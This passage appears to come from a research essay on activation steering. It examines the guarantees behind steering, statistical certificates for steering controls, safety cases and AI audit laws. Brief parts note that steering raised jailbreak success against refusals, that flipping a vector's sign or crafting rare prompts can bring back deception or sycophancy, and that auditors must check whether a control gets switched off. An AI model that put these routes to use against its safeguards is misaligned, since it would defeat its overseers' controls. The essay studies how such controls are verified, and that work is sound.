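A shift of length L can lower the score by at most L‖w‖, so when ‖w‖ = 2, lowering the score by 2 takes a shift of length at least 1. The same limit applies to raising the score to a required minimum, with the shift in the opposite direction.

This guarantee holds for every prompt, including a hostile one. It also holds at each controlled layer, because the method recalculates the shift there. But the shortest shift isn't necessarily the least damaging. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen and colleagues propose a way to estimate damage. Suppose their estimate has weights of 9 and 1 on the two directions, and w = (1.41, 1.41). To lower the score by 2, linear semantic control would use the shortest shift, (−0.71, −0.71), which has an estimated damage of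 5. The shift (−0.14, −1.27) lowers the score equally and is 28% longer, but its estimated damage is only 1.8.

### From the activation to the text

Cheng and Amo Alonso also give a condition under which their guarantee would reach the text. Let f(x) be the probe's prediction, G(x) the text that the remaining layers produce from x, and a the classifier's rating of that text. The condition is

f(x) = a(G(x)) for every activation x

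They acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice, and there are reasons to doubt that it ever holds exactly. For it to hold, any two activations with the same score would have to produce equally toxic text, even if they differed in other ways, because the probe responds only to changes along w. The probes were also only about 90% accurate for toxicity and 80% for sentiment. Finally, a single activation helps to choose a single token, but the toxicity of a reply depends on all the tokens the model samples.

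One of their own results also counts against the condition. If it held at any single layer, controlling that layer would be enough, but controlling several layers worked better.

Even if the condition held, the guarantee would cover the classifier's toxicity rating, not toxicity itself. Cheng and Amo Alonso used the same classifier to label the probes' training data and to score the replies, so their results can't reveal the classifier's mistakes.

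In tests on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the method brought the activations into the chosen range, as guaranteed. Stricter limits also led to fewer toxic or negative replies, but even the strictest didn't eliminate them. Limiting the probe's probability to 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that at most 0.5% of replies will be toxic.

The gap was widest when the prompts differed from the probes' training data. In one test, Cheng and Amo Alonso steered the models from English to Spanish with that 0.5% limit on the probability of English. The table gives the average probability, according to a language classifier, that the reply was in Spanish:

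| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

The proof applies to all twelve results, including the 0.287. Gemma often wrote in Romance languages other than Spanish, such as French or Portuguese. Its probes were trained only to distinguish English from Spanish, so they may have classified this text as Spanish because it wasn't English.

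### Feedback from layer to layer

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat a model's layers as steps in time and borrow a method from industrial control. A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller repeatedly measures how far a system is from its target and corrects it. Here the error e(k) is the average gap at layer k between the wanted activations and the steered ones, over many pairs of contrasting prompts. The push at layer k is

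u(k) = K_p e(k) + K_i [e(0) + … + e(k−1)] + K_d [e(k) − e(k−1)]

The three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. Ordinary difference-of-means steering uses only the first.

To analyse this, the paper approximates each layer as linear:

e(k+1) = A(k) [e(k) − u(k)] + d(k)

A(k) describes how a small change at one layer affects the next, and d(k) is a disturbance that covers the differences between prompts. Let M be the most that any A(k) can stretch a vector, D the largest disturbance, and q = M|1 − K_p|. With only the first term switched on and q below 1,

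‖e(k)‖ ≤ qᵏ ‖e(0)‖ + D / (1 − q)

If q is 0.5, D is 0.2 and the error starts at 8, it is at most 0.65 after five layers. The bound then levels off at 0.4. This proof is sound and shows that ordinary steering can leave a lasting error.

The second term is supposed to remove part of that error, but the proof for it contains a sign error. The proof bounds the error by repeatedly multiplying by a matrix with rows (q, Mh) and (1, 1), where h is the size of K_i. The paper argues that the error shrinks if q + Mh is below 1. However, the matrix's determinant is q − Mh, not q + Mh, and one of its eigenvalues is always above 1, so the bound grows from layer to layer.

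The claim is also too broad to be true as stated. Suppose activations are single numbers, A = 1, K_p = 1 and there are no disturbances. With K_i = −0.2, the paper's condition holds, since q = 0 and Mh = 0.2, but the correction for accumulated error pushes the wrong way and the error eventually grows by about 17% per layer. With K_i = 0.2, it shrinks by about 28% per layer. The paper's stability range for Gemma-2-9B-it is −0.23 to 0.23, which includes negative values like the one that fails here. A positive K_i fails in the same way if A is negative. A correct theorem would need a condition on the direction of A's effect as well as its size. The theorem for all three terms has the same gap because it builds on this one.

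A repaired theorem would still cover only the average error, which is zero if one prompt's activation is 5 units above its target and another's is 5 below. The theorem also assumes that the disturbances stay bounded, but in the paper's analysis of nonlinear layers, they depend on how far the activations are from their targets, which is close to what the theorem is supposed to bound.

The evidence about generated text comes from experiments. On 1,000 prompts, PID steering cut the share of toxic replies from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama-3-8B. Without the extra terms, the same method cut it to 0.68% and 1.21%. In Gemma, the difference between the two versions is smaller than the reported variation between runs. PID steering raised the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals from 93.3% to 94.9%, so better control of activations can also help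 attackers.

### Newer methods and their assumptions

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses the model's weights to predict how a push will spread through later layers. It then adapts the linear–quadratic regulator, a standard method that balances the remaining error against the size of the pushes. Accounting for later layers in this way could achieve the same effect with smaller pushes. The method assumes that each layer is close to linear near the current activation, and the paper describes its solutions as approximately optimal. A firm guarantee would also need a bound on the error in the linear approximation, which is likely to grow with the size of the push.

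Conformal risk control works on a model's outputs. It uses labelled examples to choose a setting that keeps the average loss on new cases below a target. *Taming Variability* (2025) applies it to language models, though not to steering. In that paper, a gate either accepts a reply or takes another action, such as generating a new one, and the loss counts the bad replies the gate accepts.

In the basic form of the method, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the developer picks the least strict gate for which

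(total loss on n examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 labelled replies and a target of 1%, the gate may let through at most 9 bad ones. The guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that new replies come from the same source as the labelled ones. It limits the average risk over the sets of labelled replies the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a gate that lets through more than 1%.

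The method also requires that a stricter setting never accept a reply that a looser one would reject. A steering coefficient doesn't meet this requirement, because its effect can rise and then fall as the coefficient increases, as it did in Bas and Novak's tests. A developer could still put a gate after a steered model, but the guarantee would then come from the gate.

### A bound for one frozen setting

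A statistical guarantee can cover the text itself, but only as an average over a stated distribution of prompts. The developer freezes the direction, layer and coefficient, as in Raj's procedure. They then draw prompts at random, for example from last month's conversations, and collect one reply to each. By the earlier formula for zero cases, the number of prompts needed to show a failure rate below r is

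n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − r)

where δ is the accepted chance of wrongly passing a control whose true rate is r or higher. For a rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, this gives 2,995 prompts with no failures.

Developers usually set steering strength by trial and error, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out, so it is important to fix the strength before testing. Someone who tries nine coefficients on the test prompts and reports one that had no failures has had nine chances to get that result by luck, and would need about 5,200 prompts to allow for this.

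### The cost of testing many concepts

The same problem arises when a developer makes claims about several concepts. Suppose steering is meant to keep twenty behaviours below 0.1%, but every true rate is just above that. Each behaviour has a 5% chance of passing its test, so if the tests are independent, at least one will pass wrongly 64% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error among the claims. With twenty claims, each gets 0.25%, and the chance that any of them passes wrongly is at most 5%, even if the tests aren't independent. The table gives the number of prompts needed, with no failures, to show rates below 0.1% at a joint confidence of 95%:

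| Concepts | Confidence for each | Prompts for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 20 | 99.75% | 5,989 | about 120,000 |
| 100 | 99.95% | 7,598 | about 760,000 |
| 512 | 99.99% | 9,230 | about 4.7 million |

The number of replies needed for each concept grows slowly, so most of the total comes from repeating the test. If the developer steers all twenty behaviours at once with a single frozen setting, each reply can count towards all twenty claims. About 6,000 replies are then enough, though the judge must still make 120,000 ratings.

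A test that allows no failures also rejects many good controls. A control with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, passes the 2,995-prompt test only 22% of the time. A developer testing twenty concepts, each with a true failure rate of 0.01%, would expect about 12 failures in total and would almost certainly see at least one.

The developer can solve this by using more prompts and deciding in advance how many failures to allow. With about 15,200 prompts for each of the twenty concepts, the developer can allow up to five failures per concept and still show that every failure rate is below 0.1%. If the true failure rates are 0.01% and the tests are independent, all twenty concepts pass about 91% of the time.

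### Prompts chosen by an adversary

The bound covers the average failure rate, so it can be true while some prompts fail every time. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 always makes the steered model deceive and the rest never do. The failure rate is then 0.05%, so a claim that it is below 0.1% is correct. A user who knows how to write such prompts can still get deception whenever they want, and an attacker who sends 2,000 random prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

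Attackers can also write prompts that would never appear in last month's conversations, and the bound doesn't cover those. Testing with prompts from professional attackers gives a bound for that group's prompts, but a new kind of attack could have a much higher success rate. Steering also backfires on some ordinary prompts, so an attacker may find weak points quickly.

### Changes in use

Failure rates can rise when usage changes, even if the model and the steering stay the same. Suppose the model fails on 0.02% of short chats and 5% of long ones. If 1% of the test prompts are long chats, the overall rate is 0.07%. If long chats later make up 10% of users' chats, the rate rises to 0.52%.

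A developer can allow for some change in the mix of prompts. If no kind of prompt becomes more than c times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate rises by at most a factor of c. Here long chats became ten times as common, so the rate could have risen to at most 0.7%. To claim a rate below 0.1% even after a tenfold change, the developer would have to show a rate below 0.01% in the test, which takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure. The bound doesn't cover kinds of prompt that were missing from the test, because no value of c is large enough for them.

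### Errors by the judge

If a judge flags none of 2,995 replies, the developer has shown that the judge would flag fewer than 0.1% of replies. If the judge detects only half of all failures, the true failure rate could be almost 0.2%.

The developer can estimate how many failures the judge misses by giving it replies that people have confirmed as failures. If the judge catches 80 out of 100, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 71%. Allowing for that lower rate, and splitting the accepted 5% chance of error equally between this estimate and the main test, raises the number of prompts needed from about 3,000 to about 5,200.

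False alarms are easier to deal with than missed failures, because people can check the replies that the judge flags. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would read about 30 replies in a test of 3,000. Missed failures go unnoticed because they are among the thousands of replies that nobody reads.

This correction assumes that the 100 confirmed failures resemble those that remain after steering. A judge might catch obvious lies but miss every false claim about an obscure subject. If the confirmed failures include no such claims, the estimated detection rate will be too high, and a larger test with the same judge won't reveal the problem.

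## What a certificate for a steering control would have to contain

A low failure rate means little to an outsider who doesn't know which model, prompts and coefficient it applies to. A certificate would be a signed statement of those details, with evidence for each. Safety engineers already have a format for such statements and a name for findings that undermine them.

### Safety cases and defeaters

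*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how they could work for the most advanced AI systems.

A safety case goes beyond a test report by explaining why the results support the claim. Suppose a developer claims that a steered model rarely flatters its users. A low failure rate in the test supports this claim only if the test prompts resemble real ones, the judge catches most failures, and users get the same model that the developer tested.

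A defeater is any condition, wrong assumption or gap in the evidence that weakens a safety claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". For a steering control, a defeater would be "unless the conversation is longer than the ones in the test".

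Gohar and colleagues want safety teams to record each defeater on a card that covers who found it, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the team dealt with it. They drew 16 criteria for the cards from 46 papers. Several criteria cover what happens after a fix, including its limits, the remaining risk and the events that should reopen the question. Teams also record the challenges they reject, so that later reviewers can check the reasons. So far the evidence for the cards is two case studies by Gohar and colleagues themselves, but the cards take little effort to fill in.

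### Certifying against a failure budget

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) applies a safety case to the rules under which several AI agents work together. Three agents play a game in which they hold resources and must together contribute enough to reach a shared target. If they fall short in a round, a rule determines whether an agent is eliminated and which one. Chen changed only this rule, keeping the agents and the task the same, over 33,924 games with seven models.

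The safest rule depended on the model. When the rule eliminated the richest agent, Gemini 3 Pro lost 9% of its agents on average, its best result under any of the five rules. The same rule was the worst for four other models, which lost 22% to 58% of their agents. A certificate for that rule would therefore have to name the model it applies to.

The length of the test mattered too. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the rule's text named it for elimination, and 22% of the time when the name was removed. But in three-round games the agents often worked out the hidden rule from the first elimination, and the rate was 65%. A steering control tested with Chen's method only on single replies could fail in the same way in longer conversations.

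In Chen's procedure, a developer sets maximum rates for two kinds of failure, runs trials in its own deployment and certifies only the rules that stay within both. The certificate is provisional, because the developer has to repeat the trials after changing the model, the prompt, the rule or the way the agents are coordinated.

Chen's procedure is a good template for steering, but it compares estimated failure rates with the limits and doesn't set a minimum number of trials, so a handful of games without a failure would be enough to pass. A certificate should instead compare the upper confidence bound on each failure rate with its limit.

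### The parts of the claim

The claim for a steering control has nine parts. Each needs its own evidence, and each has its own defeaters:

| Part of the claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Digital fingerprints of the tested and deployed files match | Users get a different version, such as a compressed copy |
| Concept definition | People who apply the written definition to the same replies mostly agree | People often disagree, or the definition misses cases that matter |
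| Direction | The vector works better than random and shuffled-label vectors | Those control vectors work about as well |
| Layer | The search records and the running code name the same layer | The code adds the vector somewhere else |
| Coefficient | Slightly weaker and stronger pushes give similar results | A small change in strength causes many more failures |
| Prompt population | The test uses a random sample of real prompts | The sample leaves out a common kind of prompt |
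| Direction of change | The rate falls on prompts where the baseline leaves room for a fall | The baseline is near zero, or one group of prompts gets worse |
| Maximum failure rate | The upper confidence bound is below the limit | The judge misses a whole type of failure |
| Permitted damage | Losses stay within limits on benchmarks, written answers and other safety behaviours | The model gets worse at something users need and nobody tested |

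The concept definition is probably the hardest part to get right. Sycophancy can mean accepting a user's false statement, praising poor work, or giving up a correct answer when the user objects. A control might reduce only the first, so a certificate for "sycophancy" would be too broad.

A certificate will be harder to write for deception than for sycophancy or refusal. A false statement is deceptive only if the model has some representation of the truth, and a judge can't establish that from the reply alone. A developer could create test cases in which the model demonstrably has the right information, but those cover only part of what people mean by deception.

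### A specimen for lowering sycophancy

The following certificate is for an imaginary chat model with 8 billion parameters. All of its numbers are invented.

The certificate would contain the claim that, with the control switched on, fewer than 2.5% of replies are sycophantic when a user makes a false factual statement that can be checked, and that the damage to the model stays within the limits below.

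| Part | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2 with 16-bit weights and system prompt 12 | Fingerprints of the tested and deployed files match |
| Concept definition | The reply accepts the user's false fact, although the model answers correctly when asked neutrally | Two people agreed on 285 of 300 replies |
| Direction | Difference of means from 900 matched pairs | Reduced sycophancy more than any of 100 random and 100 shuffled-label vectors |
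| Layer | Layer 14 of 32, at every token of the reply | Search records and an inspection of the running code |
| Coefficient | −0.8 class gaps | Failure rates of 1.3% to 1.9% between −0.7 and −0.9 |
| Prompt population | English conversations of up to ten turns from August 2026 | Random sample of 3,000 |
| Direction of change | Down | 240 failures without steering and 45 with it |
| Maximum failure rate | 2.5% | Upper bound of 2.4% |
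| Damage to abilities | At most 2 points on each of three benchmarks, including written maths | Largest plausible loss of 1.8 points |
| Wrongly contradicting a user who is right | At most 2% of replies | 30 cases in 3,000, with an upper bound of 1.7% |
| Harmful replies | A rise of at most 1 point | 30 cases in 3,000 without steering and 36 with it, with an upper bound of 0.9 points |
| Validity | Six months, or until a listed change | Signed by a named executive and an outside assessor |

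The certificate needs a limit on how often the model contradicts users who are right, because a model could avoid sycophancy by disagreeing with everyone. A test that included only false statements would give such a model a perfect score.

The upper bound of 2.4% allows for sampling error and for failures the judge misses. The 45 failures are 1.5% of the sample, but with sampling error the rate could be as high as 2.0%. In a separate check, the judge caught 180 of 200 failures that people had already identified, so it might detect as few as 85% of failures. Dividing 2.0% by 0.85 gives 2.4%. If the judge had caught only 160 of the 200, the bound would be 2.7% and the control would fail, even with the same 45 failures in the main test.

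The developer issues the certificate only if every part passes, so the tests don't need a Bonferroni correction for multiple claims. If one claim is false, the developer can issue the certificate only if that claim passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The drawback is that a good control has several chances to fail by bad luck.

Now suppose the outside assessor tries the control on 400 conversations of about 30 turns and finds 36 sycophantic replies, a rate of 9%. The defeater card might read:

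- **Who and when:** the outside assessor, in September 2026, on version 3.2.
- **What and where:** sycophancy returns in conversations of more than ten turns.
- **Why it matters:** users who keep arguing for a false belief may be the ones who most need correcting.
- **How the developer responded:** it limited the claim to ten turns and will reopen the question if longer conversations exceed 10% of use.
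- **Remaining risk:** the certificate gives no assurance about longer conversations.

This response is honest, but a developer could use it to exclude every group of prompts on which the control fails. The certificate should therefore give the share of real use it covers. If longer conversations make up 8% of the relevant prompts, the overall failure rate is about 2.1%, and a third of failures come from the conversations the certificate leaves out.

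### Changes that should void the certificate

Any change to the model's weights should void the whole certificate. A concept direction is specific to one model's activations, and steering vectors usually lost some of their effect when Sadeghi and Becker converted them for other models. Successive versions of one model may be more alike than two different models, but the developer would have to show that they are. The safest course is to rebuild the direction, choose the layer and coefficient again, and repeat the final test.

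Fine-tuning should also void the certificate, even if the model's ordinary behaviour looks the same. Hahm and colleagues showed in experiments that further training can change how a model responds to steering without changing its baseline behaviour.

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. A certificate concerns rare failures, and these can become much more common without a visible change elsewhere. The direction might still work well, since developers try to keep the compressed model's behaviour close to the original's. But if quantisation raised the log-odds of sycophancy by 0.5, the failure rate in the specimen would rise from 1.5% to 2.4%, and the upper bound would be far above the limit. I would suspend the certificate, keep the same direction and coefficient, and repeat the final test on the compressed model.

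A new system prompt requires the same repeat test, because even a small change of wording can greatly alter how often a behaviour appears, as it did in Hahm and colleagues' tests. This is a serious problem for companies that sell access to a model, because each customer writes a different system prompt. These companies would need to test a random sample of their customers' prompts and make the claim about the average failure rate across customers. Some customers could still have a much higher failure rate than the certificate's limit.

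A second steering vector can partly cancel the first. If u is the sycophancy direction scaled to length 1, the combined push along it is

a + b(u·w)

where a is the signed size of the first push, b is the size of the second and w is the second direction, also scaled to length 1. Suppose the control pushes 4 units against sycophancy and the developer then adds a push of 5 units towards warmth. If the cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.6, the second push adds 3 units of sycophancy back, leaving only 1 unit of the control. Even perpendicular vectors can interfere, because later layers respond to both. A model with five controls that can each be on or off has 32 possible configurations, so a certificate should list the configurations it covers.

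Small updates are harder to handle because developers may change a model's software or settings every week, and a full test each time could be impractical. A shorter check would run the same 500 prompts after each update. At the specimen's failure rate of 1.5%, the developer would expect 7 or 8 failures. If 13 or more failures triggered an alarm, the check would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time when the failure rate had not changed, and would detect a doubling of the rate about 73% of the time. This would help a developer decide when to suspend a certificate, but it is too weak a test to justify renewing one.

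### Assurance levels and access to activations

So far the developer could have done all of the testing itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that check their own work. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion and how much access that takes. Here the levels are applied to a steering control:

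| Level | Access to the model | What an assessor could check about steering | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | An interface for sending prompts, plus token scores | Failures and damage with steering on, and with it off if the developer supplies a switch | Possible now |
| 2, moderate | Partial access to key systems, with all safeguards removable | Whether the named vector causes the reduction, and whether users get the tested model | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
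| 3, high | Full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Other directions and layers, and changes after the test | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Weights, hardware checks and logs that reveal tampering | Whether the developer secretly switches the control off | Possibly late 2027 |

The first level would take weeks to a few months and cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, while the top two could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues consider these estimates very uncertain. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

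An assessor at the first level could confirm most of the numbers in the specimen, since those come from replies, but couldn't confirm that steering produced them. A hidden instruction in the system prompt, or a filter that rewrites sycophantic replies, might give the same results. This matters because the conditions for retesting depend on the method. For example, a filter could keep working after fine-tuning that makes a steering vector useless.

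With access to activations, the assessor can check that the running model adds the named vector at the named layer, then replace it with random vectors of the same length. The assessor can also reverse the vector's sign. If a push of −0.8 lowers sycophancy to 1.5%, a push of +0.8 might raise it to 40%, and anyone who gained control of the steering software could make that change. Users are protected only while the software is secure, so the certificate should also state how far the control can raise the behavior it is meant to lower.

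Developers have reasons to resist this kind of access, because weights are valuable and a vector that strengthens refusal can be reversed and used to attack the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments in which auditors can run tests without being able to take anything out. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

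Brundage and colleagues also want each certificate to name the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. They point out that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. For a steering control, I think the developer should have to show that a change is harmless before the certificate can continue, because the evidence above gives little reason to assume that it is.

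### Laws and voluntary commitments

Illinois comes closest to requiring this kind of outside check. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits.

The audit duty starts in January 2028. It applies to frontier-model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

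The auditors check whether a company follows its own published framework for catastrophic risks. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) defines these risks as mass casualties or property damage that a model contributes to by helping with weapons, carrying out autonomous attacks or escaping its developer's control. Ordinary sycophancy is outside that scope, but the audit might cover a control on deception if the company's framework relied on steering to stop a model from escaping.

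LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the framework's required topics, which include risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity and internal governance. None of the topics in the summary is specific to activations. An earlier version of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly defined a framework as documented technical and organisational protocols for managing these risks, which is broad enough to include steering. The company would still choose whether to include steering and what standard it had to meet.

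The act also requires a transparency report before a company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A company that adds a steering vector to an existing model would have to decide whether that counts as a substantial modification. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, but it may change behaviour more than light fine-tuning would.

California's SB 813, signed on September 9, 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The law doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor, and its full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't mention activations or steering. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law would be relevant evidence but wouldn't settle the case.

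AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They must give the company a signed report and avoid financial ties that could impair their independence. The rules don't specify which technical tests auditors run. MLex (2026) calls the two California laws a first step towards future audit requirements.

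The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match the Act's code of practice and California's existing transparency law (OpenAI, 2026). The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. A developer could offer steering against deception as one way to reduce the risk from such internal models, and a certificate could serve as evidence that the steering works.

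None of these requirements is specific to controls on activations. A company that wanted to certify such a control would have to write its own standard, and an Illinois auditor would check whether the company had met it. The company could choose a standard that is easy to meet, such as "steering reduces deception on internal tests".

### Whether certification is premature

One argument for narrow certificates is that developers already make claims about steering. Guide Labs' post on reducing harmful replies, for example, did not make clear which technique reduced them. A certificate would have had to name the technique, the steering strength and the prompts, and set a limit on how often the model could refuse harmless requests.

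The tests are also feasible, since the specimen needs about 15,000 replies for its main comparisons, plus the benchmarks and some human checking. Even if a control failed, the tests would produce a useful record of where it failed. Auditors also need practice before the Illinois duty begins in 2028, and a single frozen steering setting is much less to assess than a whole company.

The main argument against certificates is that people will read them too broadly. The specimen covers only average behavior, for one kind of sycophancy, in short English conversations. A vendor would probably shorten this to "certified against sycophancy". Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake, testing one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole system. A model that passed the specimen's tests could still praise a user's dangerous plan, because the specimen's definition of sycophancy covers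 only false facts.

Incentives could make this worse. Under SB 813, an approved auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. Gohar and colleagues worry that poorly documented defeaters make audits easier to game and create false confidence. A developer that could use a certificate in court would have another reason to look for an easy test.

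Auditors also have no agreed standard to apply. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing criteria for frontier AI aren't yet detailed enough or widely accepted. One alternative is to grade the evidence without certifying anything. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) does this for robots, with six levels that run from no substantiated trustworthiness to trustworthiness that lasts through controlled changes. Each grade applies only to a particular system, task and environment. Buyers could still easily treat one of the grades as a pass.

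I think the case for narrow certificates is good for behaviours like the sycophancy in the specimen, where people can check each failure and the baseline failure rate is high enough to leave room for a reduction. The case is much weaker for deception, where the definition is disputed and failures are rare. It is also much weaker for claims about determined attackers, and certifying safety from them based on last month's conversations would be worse than issuing no certificate.

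Researchers could measure how badly people misread certificates. They could show the specimen to buyers of AI systems and ask whether it covers long conversations, flattery about poor work and a fine-tuned copy of the model. If most buyers wrongly answered yes, developers should give such documents only to auditors and engineers until they find a clearer format.
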